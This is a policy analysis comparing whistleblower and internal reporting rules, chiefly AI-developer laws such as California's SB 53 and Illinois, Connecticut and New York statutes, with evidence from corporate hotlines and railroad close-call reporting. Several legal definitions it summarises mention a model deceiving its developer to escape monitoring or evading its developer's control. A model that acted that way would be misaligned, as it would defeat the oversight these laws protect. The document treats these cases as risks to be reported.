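Rewards are a much weaker incentive for someone who wants to report a manager. Suppose an engineer in Yunnan could earn 5,000 yuan and thinks there is a 40% chance that investigators will confirm the report. The reward is then worth 2,000 yuan on average. A 30% chance of retaliation that would cost 60,000 yuan in lost wages adds an expected loss of 18,000 yuan. (Only the 5,000 yuan figure is real.) The engineer might still report, but would need a reason other than the money. US reward programmes can offer far more, but they pay for external reports.

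Rewards can also distort reporting. If a bigger hazard earns a bigger reward, a worker might wait for a small leak to grow. Yunnan reduces this temptation by paying only the first person to report a problem. It also excludes safety staff, their close relatives and anyone reporting on their behalf, so that nobody earns a bonus for doing their own job. However, safety staff may know the most about the worst problems.

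Quotas are another risk. In Shanghai, a construction firm can't get the top safety rating if it has a scheme but doesn't really use it. The easiest way to prove a scheme is active is to show an inspector a long ledger of reports, so a manager might demand five a month from every team. Workers would then photograph minor problems such as untidy cables to meet the quota, and somebody would have to find the small hazards that matter among those reports.

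Reporting channels that offer no rewards also attract poor reports. Japanese firms told the review committee that some people seemed to be using the channel to get a better post or have a disliked colleague moved. The committee wanted the government to study the problem before considering new penalties. The EU already requires member states to penalise people who knowingly make false reports, and Yunnan threatens legal action against people who invent accusations.

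### Can a scheme run by management carry reports against management?

China's schemes formally cover such reports. Shanghai's list of hazards includes managers ordering unsafe work and the falsification of safety data. But the accused manager's own firm checks the report, the worker signs for the reward, and the firm publicises the scheme's results on its website or noticeboards. Li says that internal reports, unlike tip-offs to the government, are open and known to the workforce. Publicity may encourage colleagues to report loose handrails, but it would give the engineer a good reason not to report the certificate.

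Yunnan's scheme has a better chance, because the parent company can overrule the manager and may never learn the engineer's name. But the parent may still want the plant to run on schedule. The engineer is also not allowed to report the same problem to several bodies at once, and can turn to another authority only if the first recipient rejects the report or fails to deal with it in time. The EU directive would let the engineer go straight to the authority.

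The EU and Japan have not fully ensured that reports are handled impartially either. EU firms must name an impartial person to follow up reports, but that person can be an employee whose salary the firm decides. In Japan, official research into corporate scandals found that workers held back from reporting partly because they feared that people involved in the wrongdoing would handle the report. The Japanese government issued revised guidelines in March 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japan 2026 Guidelines Update for Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026). The law firm Atsumi & Sakai (2026), which reviewed the draft, expected wider requirements to keep investigations independent of top executives, exclude people with conflicts of interest and check that corrective measures had worked.

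A worker who can't trust any of this needs a way to report outside the firm. Shanghai's plan requires firms to tell workers that they may go to the government if the firm ignores a major hazard, conceals an accident or breaks safety law. An engineer in Shanghai who found a false certificate would probably do better to use that right than to claim the reward.

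## What must AI developers do?

In the June 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, staff at AI companies asked for a safe way to report danger, which no AI law yet gave them. The prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, according to SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024).

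The letter asked companies to commit to four things:

- no agreements that stop people from criticising the company over risks
- a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise
- a culture in which staff can criticise the company's handling of risks openly
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

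The word "verifiably" matters at an AI company because the employer usually owns the laptops, the chat system and the logs of who opened which file. The last request is the hardest to grant, because a test result showing that a model can help build a weapon might help someone build one. The signatories accepted that people should first try a private process, if an adequate one exists.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, granted some of this the following year. It bans contracts that stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers, and requires the largest developers to run an anonymous reporting channel. Reports made through that channel go only to the company, and the law does not explicitly protect people who go public.

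### Whom SB 53 covers

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must tell staff about their rights and must not retaliate against whistleblowers, but only large ones must provide an internal reporting channel. A start-up with revenues below the threshold would not need a channel, although its model could be just as dangerous.

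According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026 were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as large. The list has probably grown since, but outsiders can't easily check, because companies don't have to disclose how much computing went into a new model in the report SB 53 requires them to publish about it.

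The right to use the channel belongs to covered employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries after a company loses control of a model, and theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) that causes injury or property damage. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

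A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities is clearly a covered employee. The Institute for Law & AI thinks someone in information security could be too, since protecting model weights is part of that job. But a court might decide the term covers only the safety team, or only the part of it that works on catastrophic risks.

### Which reports it protects

Covered employees can report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. To count as a catastrophic risk, a danger has to meet several conditions:

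- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- It could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property.
- The harm would come from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

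A risk doesn't count if it comes from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as property damage.

These conditions exclude some serious dangers. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a risk of 49 deaths does not qualify, whereas New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. A model that could kill hundreds of people at different times and in different ways might fail the single-incident test. The definition also excludes human-directed cyberattacks, however large. An employee would have to think through all of this before reporting, when nobody may know how much harm the model could do.

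However, SB 53's whistleblower rules cover any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes, while its transparency rules mostly concern frontier models. A covered employee could therefore also report a dangerous smaller model.

Covered employees can also report breaches of the transparency rules, and this may prove the more useful right. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Bullock and Arnold thought it highly uncertain whether a company that misdescribed a cyberattack test would be breaking the law. In California it now would be, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A large developer also breaks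 the law if it ignores its own framework, which closes a gap that Bommasani and colleagues identified.

California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation, so someone who reports breaches like these doesn't have to be a covered employee. SB 53 created new legal duties, which expanded what all employees could safely report.

### How the channel must work

A large frontier developer must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. It must give whoever made the report a monthly update on the investigation and on what the company has done in response.

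The company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director accused in the report. The Institute for Law & AI considers this the channel's most important feature. The law refers to the reports themselves, so executives should find it harder to reduce a frightening test result to one line in a list of closed cases.

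The timetable may still be too slow. Suppose a safety tester files a report on 5 January and the company plans to release the model on 20 January. The first update could arrive on 5 February, and the directors might not see the report until the end of March. SB 53 does not require the company to delay the release or finish the investigation by any date. California's monthly updates come sooner than the feedback required by the EU's whistleblower directive, which can take three months, but both could come too late in this case.

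SB 53 leaves most other details to the company, including who should investigate and how to keep names confidential. The Institute for Law & AI worries that a company might assign the channel to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or to an executive whom someone may want to report. Unlike Japan's amended law, SB 53 also doesn't explicitly forbid companies to look for the person behind an anonymous report. Keeping other staff out of the channel would make that search easier, because fewer people could have sent the report.

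All frontier developers must give covered employees clear notice of their rights. They can either display a notice at work and send an equivalent one to new and remote staff, or write to each covered employee once a year and get an acknowledgement. The low awareness of channels in the Japanese survey suggests that this requirement is useful. It may also help people find out whether the company considers them covered, since the company has to decide whom to notify.

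### One test result, three workers

Suppose a large frontier developer in California tests a new model and finds that it gives expert-level help in making a nerve agent, including steps that nobody could find elsewhere. The company plans to release the model in two weeks, with safeguards that look easy to bypass. A safety tester ran the test, and an independent contractor checked the results. A sales employee saw them in a slide deck sent to the wrong mailing list.

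The safety tester is a covered employee and can use the channel. The tester can also report directly to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a boss, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate. SB 53 forbids retaliation for any of these reports if the tester has reasonable cause to believe the danger is real.

The contractor has no right to use the channel and no protection under SB 53 or California's general whistleblower law, because both cover only employees. Someone who works full time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that they are an employee, but few people would want to rely on that. The contractor could tell the tester, who could then make the report. The company might still guess where the information came from and not renew the contract.

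The sales employee is probably not a covered employee. The company may let everyone use the channel, but it doesn't have to. California's general law doesn't help someone who reports the danger, because the company has not broken a law yet.

Now suppose the company releases the model and knowingly publishes a false statement that the model gave no meaningful help with chemical weapons. This statement violates SB 53, and the sales employee can now report it with legal protection. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the protection should also apply if the sales employee reports a violation through the internal channel, as long as the company lets them use it.

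| Worker | Right to use the channel | Protection for reporting the danger | Protection for reporting the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tester | Yes | Yes, with reasonable cause | Yes, with reasonable cause |
| Contractor | No | No | No |
| Sales employee | Probably not, unless the company allows it | Probably not | Yes, with reasonable cause |

The sales employee is, oddly, protected only once the company has lied and the model is already available. Excluding the contractor may do more harm. AI companies often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), so contractors may be among the first to see a dangerous result.

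### Good faith and reasonable cause

A covered employee can use the internal channel if they believe in "good faith", meaning honestly, that there is a danger or a violation. Protection from retaliation under SB 53 requires "reasonable cause to believe" it, which means that the belief is honest and that a reasonable person would think the facts support it.

Suppose the nerve agent result came from a scoring error. If the error was hard to spot, the tester's belief was honest and reasonable, so SB 53 protects the tester even though the report was wrong. But if a colleague had pointed out the error by email and the tester didn't take it seriously, a court might find the belief honest but unreasonable. In that case, the tester was still entitled to use the channel, but would have no retaliation claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished them.

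This gap, which the Institute for Law & AI identified, is probably narrow. The reasonable cause standard generally favors whistleblowers, and employees who test models will usually have some evidence. But employees have to guess in advance how a court would judge them, so a cautious one might wait for a second test before reporting an early doubt that the company should want to hear about. Lawmakers could close the gap by applying the good faith standard to retaliation over internal reports as well.

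### A $10,000 fine and a $1 million cap

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that makes a false statement about catastrophic risk or fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. This penalty does not cover retaliation or failure to set up an internal reporting channel.

The state's Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, according to the Institute for Law & AI. *Don't Labor Under New Laws* (2024), a note from CalCPA, the state's accountants' association, explains that the maximum applies per employee for each violation, so punishing five people could cost $50,000. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes, and $1 million, the possible fine for lying about a test, in less than 18 hours. Neither fine would hurt it much, but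 it is strange that the fine for lying could be 100 times larger than the fine for firing the person who exposed the lie.

A lawsuit is probably a bigger worry for the company. An employee who wins can get damages and legal fees. The employee first has to show that the report contributed to the punishment, and the company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. While the case continues, a judge can also temporarily order the company not to retaliate, and has to consider whether the company's behaviour would frighten other covered employees into silence.

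The consequences are less clear for a company that punishes nobody but never opens a reporting channel. A covered employee could perhaps sue, since a court can award legal fees for a successful case over any violation of the whistleblower section. But the employee would be suing a current employer over the missing channel, and might struggle to show any loss.

### Illinois and Connecticut

Illinois's governor signed a similar law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), in July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its requirement for an internal reporting channel repeats California's almost word for word, including the monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors. Covered employees can also report to the state's emergency management agency.

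The sales employee would be much better off in Illinois. The state's general Whistleblower Act protects any employee who tells a supervisor, a board member or a government agency about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The employee needs only a good faith belief, and the danger doesn't have to threaten more than 50 people. SB 315 also protects any employee who reports a breach of the new AI law in good faith, and it doesn't specify who has to receive the report. This should close the gap between the two standards of belief for most reports.

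Illinois's law has other weaknesses. It has no equivalent of California's rules on the burden of proof and temporary court orders, and it creates no new right to sue, so a worker would have to rely on the general Whistleblower Act. The penalty provision, which sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, doesn't mention the channel. The part that keeps employees' reports out of public records also seems to contain a drafting mistake, because it refers to reports made under section 30 of the act, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20. A court would probably see what lawmakers meant, but the mistake could leave nervous employees unsure whether their reports are covered.

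Under the Illinois law, whistleblower protections begin in 2027, but large developers don't need a safety framework or an independent audit until 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). As a result, employees will have fewer possible violations to report in the first year.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), which also covers subjects such as AI companions, requires large frontier developers to open an anonymous reporting channel by 1 January 2027. They must give whistleblowers "reasonable" updates, which might be less frequent than monthly, and share reports with directors every quarter. Of the three states, only Connecticut sets a specific fine for breaking the channel duty, though the maximum is just $1,000 per violation. The attorney general can also ask a court to order the company to comply, which would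 probably be more effective.

Connecticut's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out a model evading the control of its developer or user, as Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) notes. An employee whose job is to prevent loss of control is covered by the law, but may not be able to use the channel to report that a model could escape unless the escape might also lead to a harm the definition does include, such as a major cyberattack.

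The wording on retaliation is also awkward. Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*, another law firm's note, describes the law as forbidding retaliation, but read literally, the law forbids rules, policies and contracts that allow retaliation. A manager who punishes a tester without any such policy might argue that the section doesn't apply, and the tester might then have to rely on the state's older whistleblower law.

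### New York's missing whistleblower section

New York's RAISE Act does not require AI developers to set up internal whistleblowing channels. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, generally within 72 hours. Its rules on frontier developers also do not ban retaliation against whistleblowers.

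An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act protected employees and contractors who reported AI safety risks. Lawmakers removed that section before passing the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, said New York's labour law already covered most or all of the same conduct.

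This is a fair answer on retaliation, since the Institute for Law & AI describes New York's general law as broader than California's. New York's law covers contractors and protects reports of dangers even when no law has been broken. All three workers in the example might therefore have some protection in New York. But the RAISE Act doesn't require developers to give any of them someone inside the company to report to. The table compares the four state AI laws.

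| | California | Illinois | Connecticut | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must run a channel | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Nobody |
| When the channel duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | By 1 January 2027 | – |
| What the channel is for | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the AI law | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the AI law | Catastrophic risks, with a narrower definition | – |
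| Updates to the reporter | Monthly | Monthly | "Reasonable" | – |
| Reports to directors | Quarterly | Quarterly | Quarterly | – |
| Specific fine for having no channel | None | None | Up to $1,000 | – |

### The European Union

The EU's whistleblower directive already requires all but the smallest firms to have an internal reporting channel, so the EU didn't need a new requirement for AI developers. The EU's AI Act adds breaches of its own rules to what people can report under the directive. Those rules require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Releasing the nerve agent model with flimsy safeguards could therefore be a breach, even if the company never lied about it.

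If the three workers were in Paris, the directive could protect all of them, including the contractor, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported. The company would have to open its channel to the tester and the sales employee, because the directive doesn't limit access to people who work on safety.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists signs of a healthy safety culture, including reporting channels that staff use, yearly reminders about the company's whistleblower policy, and no retaliation against workers who tell the authorities about serious risks.

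The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, has an online tool that lets people report suspected breaches anonymously and exchange messages with officials afterwards. A worker in the EU can therefore report through a company channel or to a specialist regulator.

This does less for the many AI researchers who work in California. A tester in San Francisco could send a report to the AI Office, but SB 53 doesn't name that office as a recipient, and a European court may not be able to do much about a dismissal in California.

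### Federal proposals

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would forbid employers across the AI industry from retaliating against employees and contractors who report violations of federal law or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Workers could report inside the company, to a regulator or to Congress. A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor first and could later go to court. An amendment to the annual defence bill and a draft called the Great American AI Act contain similar proposals.

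The Senate bill would protect all three workers in the example, with no threshold of 50 deaths and no need to work out who counts as a covered employee. But it doesn't require developers to have an internal reporting channel. Bullock and Arnold argue that a ban on retaliation costs companies very little, which may help explain why federal lawmakers started with one.

The state and federal approaches could work well together, since the state approach provides an internal reporting channel and the federal one protects more people. But SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress replaced the states' AI laws with only a ban on retaliation, contractors would gain protection and safety testers would lose their right to a channel.

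### What the companies promise

Some developers promised internal reporting channels before any AI law required them. In 2024 OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, which lets staff report anonymously through a hotline and forbids retaliation. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised a way for staff to report breaches of the policy anonymously to the executive in charge of it. It also promised protection from retaliation and a route for passing reports to board members.

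A company can offer its reporting channel to more people than the law requires, and OpenAI's covers staff in general. But a company can also change a voluntary policy at any time. Anthropic's promise mainly concerned breaches of its own rules, so an employee who thought those rules were too weak might have had nothing to report.

SB 53 may have made some of these promises enforceable. A large developer's published framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure it follows its own safety procedures. A company that describes its reporting channel there but doesn't run it as promised arguably violates its framework, which would expose it to a penalty of up to $1 million. Cautious lawyers might therefore advise companies to leave the channel out of the framework.

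### Arguments about SB 53

According to a California Assembly committee analysis, Anthropic and a large coalition of civil society, labour and AI safety groups supported SB 53 when it was a bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other business groups opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. The bill contained much more than whistleblower rules, so these positions don't show what each group thought of its internal reporting channel.

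Even critics of the whistleblower section like parts of it. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) calls it a step forward to recognise that employees need a secure channel and reminders of their rights. The Institute for Law & AI praises the channel's anonymity and monthly updates, and the employee's freedom to go straight to the authorities instead. It also sees an advantage in limiting reports of catastrophic risk to covered employees, since people who work on these risks will probably make better-informed reports.

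That last argument supports limiting who can use the channel, since a company might reasonably worry that hundreds of confused reports from other departments would bury the serious ones. It is a weaker defense of SB 53, which also denies employees in those departments its protection for reporting the danger to anyone else. Denying them that protection does nothing to keep the channel clear, and Illinois protects them without opening the channel to everyone.

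Another criticism is that SB 53 relies on employees to report dangers that the company could report itself. Companies must report critical safety incidents, but most of these involve harm that has already happened. They must also send summaries of some risk assessments to the state, but only for models they use internally. In the nerve agent example, the company doesn't have to warn the Office of Emergency Services before releasing the model, so the state may not find out in time if the tester stays quiet.

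### Can state offices assess a technical report?

If the tester gives up on the internal channel and sends the results to California's attorney general, someone there would have to judge whether the test was sound, whether the dangerous steps were already public, and whether the safeguards would hold. This takes knowledge of chemistry and machine learning, and probably access to the model. SB 53 doesn't give the attorney general a right to test the model.

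The Institute for Law & AI doubts that the state is ready to handle such reports. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services need specialist help to evaluate them. The attorney general also has no clear mandate to intervene if a company has created a danger without breaking a law, and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. Covered employees can also report to a federal authority, but none has established that it is responsible for these risks. Officials may therefore be least able to act on the reports that SB 53 newly protects, which concern dangers that involve no violation of the law.

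The attorney general's whistleblower hotline may not solve the problem, because its staff refer calls to the appropriate government body, and there may be no such body for a nerve agent test. The tester could also use the state's form for critical safety incidents, which is open to the public. But nobody has been harmed yet, so the result may not count as an incident. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from companies, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

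Illinois and New York at least can pay for expertise, because large frontier developers will cover the cost of administering the law in both states. They will pay fees to Illinois's emergency management agency and a levy for a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The offices may still be unable to recruit people who understand the models, since AI companies can usually pay those people more. New York's office would also have to rely on workers contacting it without AI-specific protection.

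A regulator may not know what to do with a report about an AI developer. This strengthens the case for internal channels, because the people who read the report inside the company should at least understand it. But it also means the company has less to fear from ignoring the report, even if the report might go to the regulator next.

From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. Illinois's yearly report must cover incidents but need not cover employees' reports. None of these states requires companies to publish how many reports they receive through their internal channels or what they did in response.

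## Do internal channels find and fix dangers?

A law requiring internal channels can prevent accidents only if firms set up channels that work, workers use them to report dangers, and someone fixes those dangers before they hurt anyone. Most studies cover only one or two of these steps. The largest study covers company hotlines in the US, but it measures lawsuits and fines, not accidents. The best evidence on accidents comes from a programme that US railroad workers used to report hazards and their own mistakes, not to accuse their bosses.

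### Hotlines and lawsuits

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US firms. The data came from NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines for other companies. The researchers asked for the data themselves and took no money for the work, according to a NAVEX Global press release, *Independent Ground-Breaking Research Shows Strong Return on Investment for Whistleblower Hotline Use* (2018). They could see how much information each report contained, how thoroughly managers reviewed it, how long the review took and how it ended, but not the names or text in the reports.

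Stubben and Welch treated a hotline as more active if it received more reports, if the reports contained more information and if managers reviewed them more often. Firms with more reports went on to face fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and paid smaller amounts.

*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives the size of the link between hotline use and lawsuits. It summarizes an earlier draft that covered over 900 firms. The table compares firms whose hotline use differs by one standard deviation. If use follows a bell curve, that is the difference between an average firm and one that uses its hotline more than about five-sixths of the others.

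| | Over the next year | Over the next three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending material lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total settlements | 8.9% less | 20.4% less |

If an average firm pays $10 million in settlements in a year, the more active firm would pay about $890,000 less. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, another summary of the 2018 work, gives 3.8% and 9.1% for the first year, so the estimates seem to have changed slightly between drafts.

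Stubben and Welch found no evidence that firms with active hotlines had more reports to regulators, so their study doesn't support the worry that a hotline will get staff into the habit of complaining, including to the government. NAVEX Global claims in a press release that those firms had fewer reports, which goes further than Stubben and Welch's own summary. Even if reports did fall, firms might have either fixed their problems or kept them quiet.

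### Why more reports may be a good sign

Welch and Stubben (2020), in *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing*, argue that all companies have problems, and that the number of hotline reports mostly reflects whether employees trust managers enough to raise those problems. The firms with the most reports had fewer lawsuits, the opposite of what we would expect if the number of reports mainly tracked wrongdoing.

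The firms that used their hotlines most also fit this explanation. They tended to be older and more profitable. Firms used their hotlines less when shareholders had less power over managers, and when their accounts relied more on discretionary accruals, which are estimates that managers can use to make profits look higher.

But these differences also make it harder to credit the hotline. A well-run firm may advertise its hotline, train its supervisors and obey the law, and might have stayed out of court even if nobody had called. The study shows a correlation and can't separate the effect of the reports from that of good management.

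Stubben and Welch's study also can't show what legally requiring a channel achieves. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires all listed US firms to provide a channel for accounting complaints, so the study compared firms whose hotlines were used more with firms whose hotlines were used less, not firms with and without hotlines.

The subject of the reports is another limit. Speeki's *What's in that whistleblowing report?*, a blog post from another vendor, lists 54.9% of them as personnel matters, 15.7% as business ethics and 11.8% as misuse of company assets. A firm that hears early about a harassing manager can settle the matter before anyone sues. Handling such accusations against superiors is worthwhile, but it reveals little about whether the same firm would stop a restart to test a pressure vessel.

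Welch and Stubben found that second-hand reports were more likely than first-hand ones to help a firm avoid litigation and fines, and this may apply more widely. First-hand reports tend to be about people's own minor grievances, such as a broken thermostat, while second-hand reports are more likely to concern a colleague's serious misconduct. This is an argument against limiting a channel to the staff closest to a risk, as California's SB 53 allows. A sales employee who sees a dangerous test result in someone else's slides has only second-hand knowledge, but could still give an investigator a place to start.

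Surprisingly, reports with few details were also particularly useful. Some compliance officers said that people often leave out details to find out who will respond before they say more. The investigator can get those details only if they can reach the person who made the report. In the hotline data, 71.5% of people gave their names.

### Close calls on the railroads

US railroad workers have long had reasons to keep quiet about mistakes. Managers relied heavily on discipline, and a 1908 law compensates injured workers only if they prove that the railroad was negligent, so each side gains by blaming the other. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US rail safety regulator, set up the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) to overcome this reluctance.

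The system works like this:

1. A worker sends a report of a close call to a third party outside the railroad, now the space agency NASA.
2. NASA interviews the worker if it needs more detail, removes anything that could identify them and sends the report to a review team at the railroad.
3. The team, usually made up of union members, managers and FRA inspectors, looks for the causes and recommends repairs or other changes.
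4. Senior managers decide on the changes and put them into effect.

In return, the worker gets protection from discipline, even for some mistakes that managers already know about, such as running through a switch (driving a train through misaligned points and damaging them). C3RS therefore combines outside collection of reports with an internal process for fixing problems. It resembles near-miss reporting more than whistleblowing, since many workers report something they did themselves.

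*Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) followed the first four sites for about five years each. The sites were parts of two freight railroads, Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific, and two passenger railroads, Amtrak and New Jersey Transit. The evaluators give their results by site number.

| Site | What they counted | Before, or at times of low use | After, or at times of high use | Change | Comparison site |
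|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Derailments from human factors, per 100,000 cars moved | 4.85 | 2.87 | −41% | +9%, not significant |
| 2 | Derailments from damaged switches, per month | 0.80 | 0.56 | −30% | None |
| 2 | Injuries, per month | 9.29 | 7.60 | −18% | None |
| 3 | Derailments in the yard, per month | 3.2 | 2.6 | −20%, not significant | None |
| 4 | All derailments, per year | 22 | 15 | −32% | −40% |

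Derailments at Site 4 fell by about a third, but they fell by even more on the rest of the railroad, so the drop does not show that the programme reduced them. Sites 2 and 3 had no such comparison, so some of their improvement could also have come from changes unrelated to the programme.

The best evidence comes from Site 1. Workers there sent in many reports about derailments, and the railroad responded by adding a camera to the yard, making switch positions easier to see and changing its procedures. Derailments then fell sharply, while they did not change significantly at another site on the same railroad. However, Site 1 started with more than twice the other site's derailment rate, and a place with an unusually bad record may improve anyway. Its high starting rate is less likely than usual to have been bad luck, because the "before" period lasted three and a half years.

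At Site 2, the evaluators could explain how reports prevented accidents. Crews who ran through a switch used to try to repair it themselves without telling anyone, and if they got it wrong, the next train could derail. Once they were protected from discipline, they told a manager, who had the switch fixed immediately, without a long investigation or a new policy.

The evaluators compared months when workers sent C3RS at least one report of a run-through switch with months when they sent none. The evaluators adjusted for snow because the later winters were unusually bad. In their statistical model, a month with a report had about half (e^−0.702) as many derailments as a month with the same snowfall and no report. But the model makes the strong assumption that twice as much snow brings twice as many derailments, so the unadjusted drop of 30% may be a safer figure.

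Injuries at Site 2 fell while the review team was getting changes made, then returned to their old level for over a year after many of the team's members left at once. This pattern is more convincing than a single drop, but team members had helped decide which changes counted, and therefore which months belonged in the high-use period. At several sites the evaluators also chose what to measure after hearing from staff about what had improved, which makes it easier to find a success.

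Site 3 held 39% fewer discipline hearings and avoided an estimated $890,000 in costs. This is good for the railroad and its workers but weak evidence about safety, because the programme itself protects people from discipline. The evaluators had rejected lost certificates as a measure of speeding at Site 1 for a similar reason. Drivers who reported themselves kept their certificates, so the number lost would have fallen even if nobody slowed down.

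### What the railroads did with the reports

Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, sorted the changes that railroads made in response to C3RS reports. Administrative or organisational changes made up 43.5%, symbolic ones (such as signs and warnings) 27.2% and behavioural ones 13.8%. Only 15.5% were engineering changes, which safety engineers generally prefer because a change to the equipment keeps working when people are tired or in a hurry.

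Multer and colleagues also found that reports lacked detail, took a long time to process, and were harder to keep confidential at small railroads. Railroads had trouble making and tracking changes. Without a record of a change, it is very hard to tell later whether it worked.

Both freight railroads left C3RS after the first trials. In March 2023, all the largest freight railroads promised to join, and one of them ran a pilot for train drivers and conductors at three terminals. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes workers who doubted that the programme would protect them. The pilot was originally due to last only a year, and the railroad had previously dropped other safety schemes after a year, so it was sensible to wait and see whether this one survived. Many staff also missed the launch, which was held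 over two days in the rooms where crews report for work.

Each terminal had its own review team. The teams knew their sites well enough to make changes even when a report was vague, but they rarely passed lessons on to other terminals. One team replaced some outdated terminology at its terminal. When the evaluators asked whether other terminals had the same problem, the team said that they probably did, but it had not proposed a wider change. The evaluators studied how the pilot ran and did not study whether the number of accidents fell.

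### When more reports are not a good sign

Workers at Site 4 sent in more than three times as many reports per person as those at any other site, yet the site made the fewest improvements and saw no benefit in derailments. Some workers seemed more interested in protection from discipline than in explaining what had happened. During the trial, the share of workers at Site 4 willing to file a report fell from 82% to 62%. Unwilling workers most often said reporting was too much bother, while others feared punishment or expected nothing to change. At Sites 1 and 2, willingness rose from about half to 83%.

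Ranney and colleagues concluded that the detail in reports matters more than their number. Welch and Stubben found vague reports useful, and the two findings are compatible if a vague report leads to a conversation. A hotline investigator can usually call the person who reported and ask for details, since most people give their names. A railroad review team never learns who wrote the report, so it depends on NASA to ask follow-up questions.

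A rising incident count can also result from better reporting. At Site 1, incidents in a category made up mainly of run-through switches rose from 0.3 to 2.8 a month because managers had started to hear about such incidents. Derailments at the yard were falling over the same period, but anyone looking only at the railroad's incident database would have thought the yard was becoming much more dangerous.

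A regulator shouldn't assume that the firm with the most reports is the safest. The reward for reporting also affects what people report. Protection from discipline at Site 4 may have encouraged people, as cash payments did in China's schemes, to file reports that were more useful to themselves than for preventing accidents.

### Aviation and hospitals

C3RS copied much of its design from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report incidents and hazards in return for some protection from discipline. NASA's staff analyse the reports, add them to a public database and warn the industry about problems through newsletters and research. By 2013 the system had received more than 1.1 million reports, according to Ranney and colleagues.

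That figure shows that people in aviation will report hazards and their own errors in very large numbers, but not how many accidents the reports prevented. The system has covered the whole country for decades, so there is no obvious comparison group of American pilots without it, and aircraft, training and air traffic control have all changed over the same period. The system is also external, so its success would not prove that workers trust their own employer with the same information.

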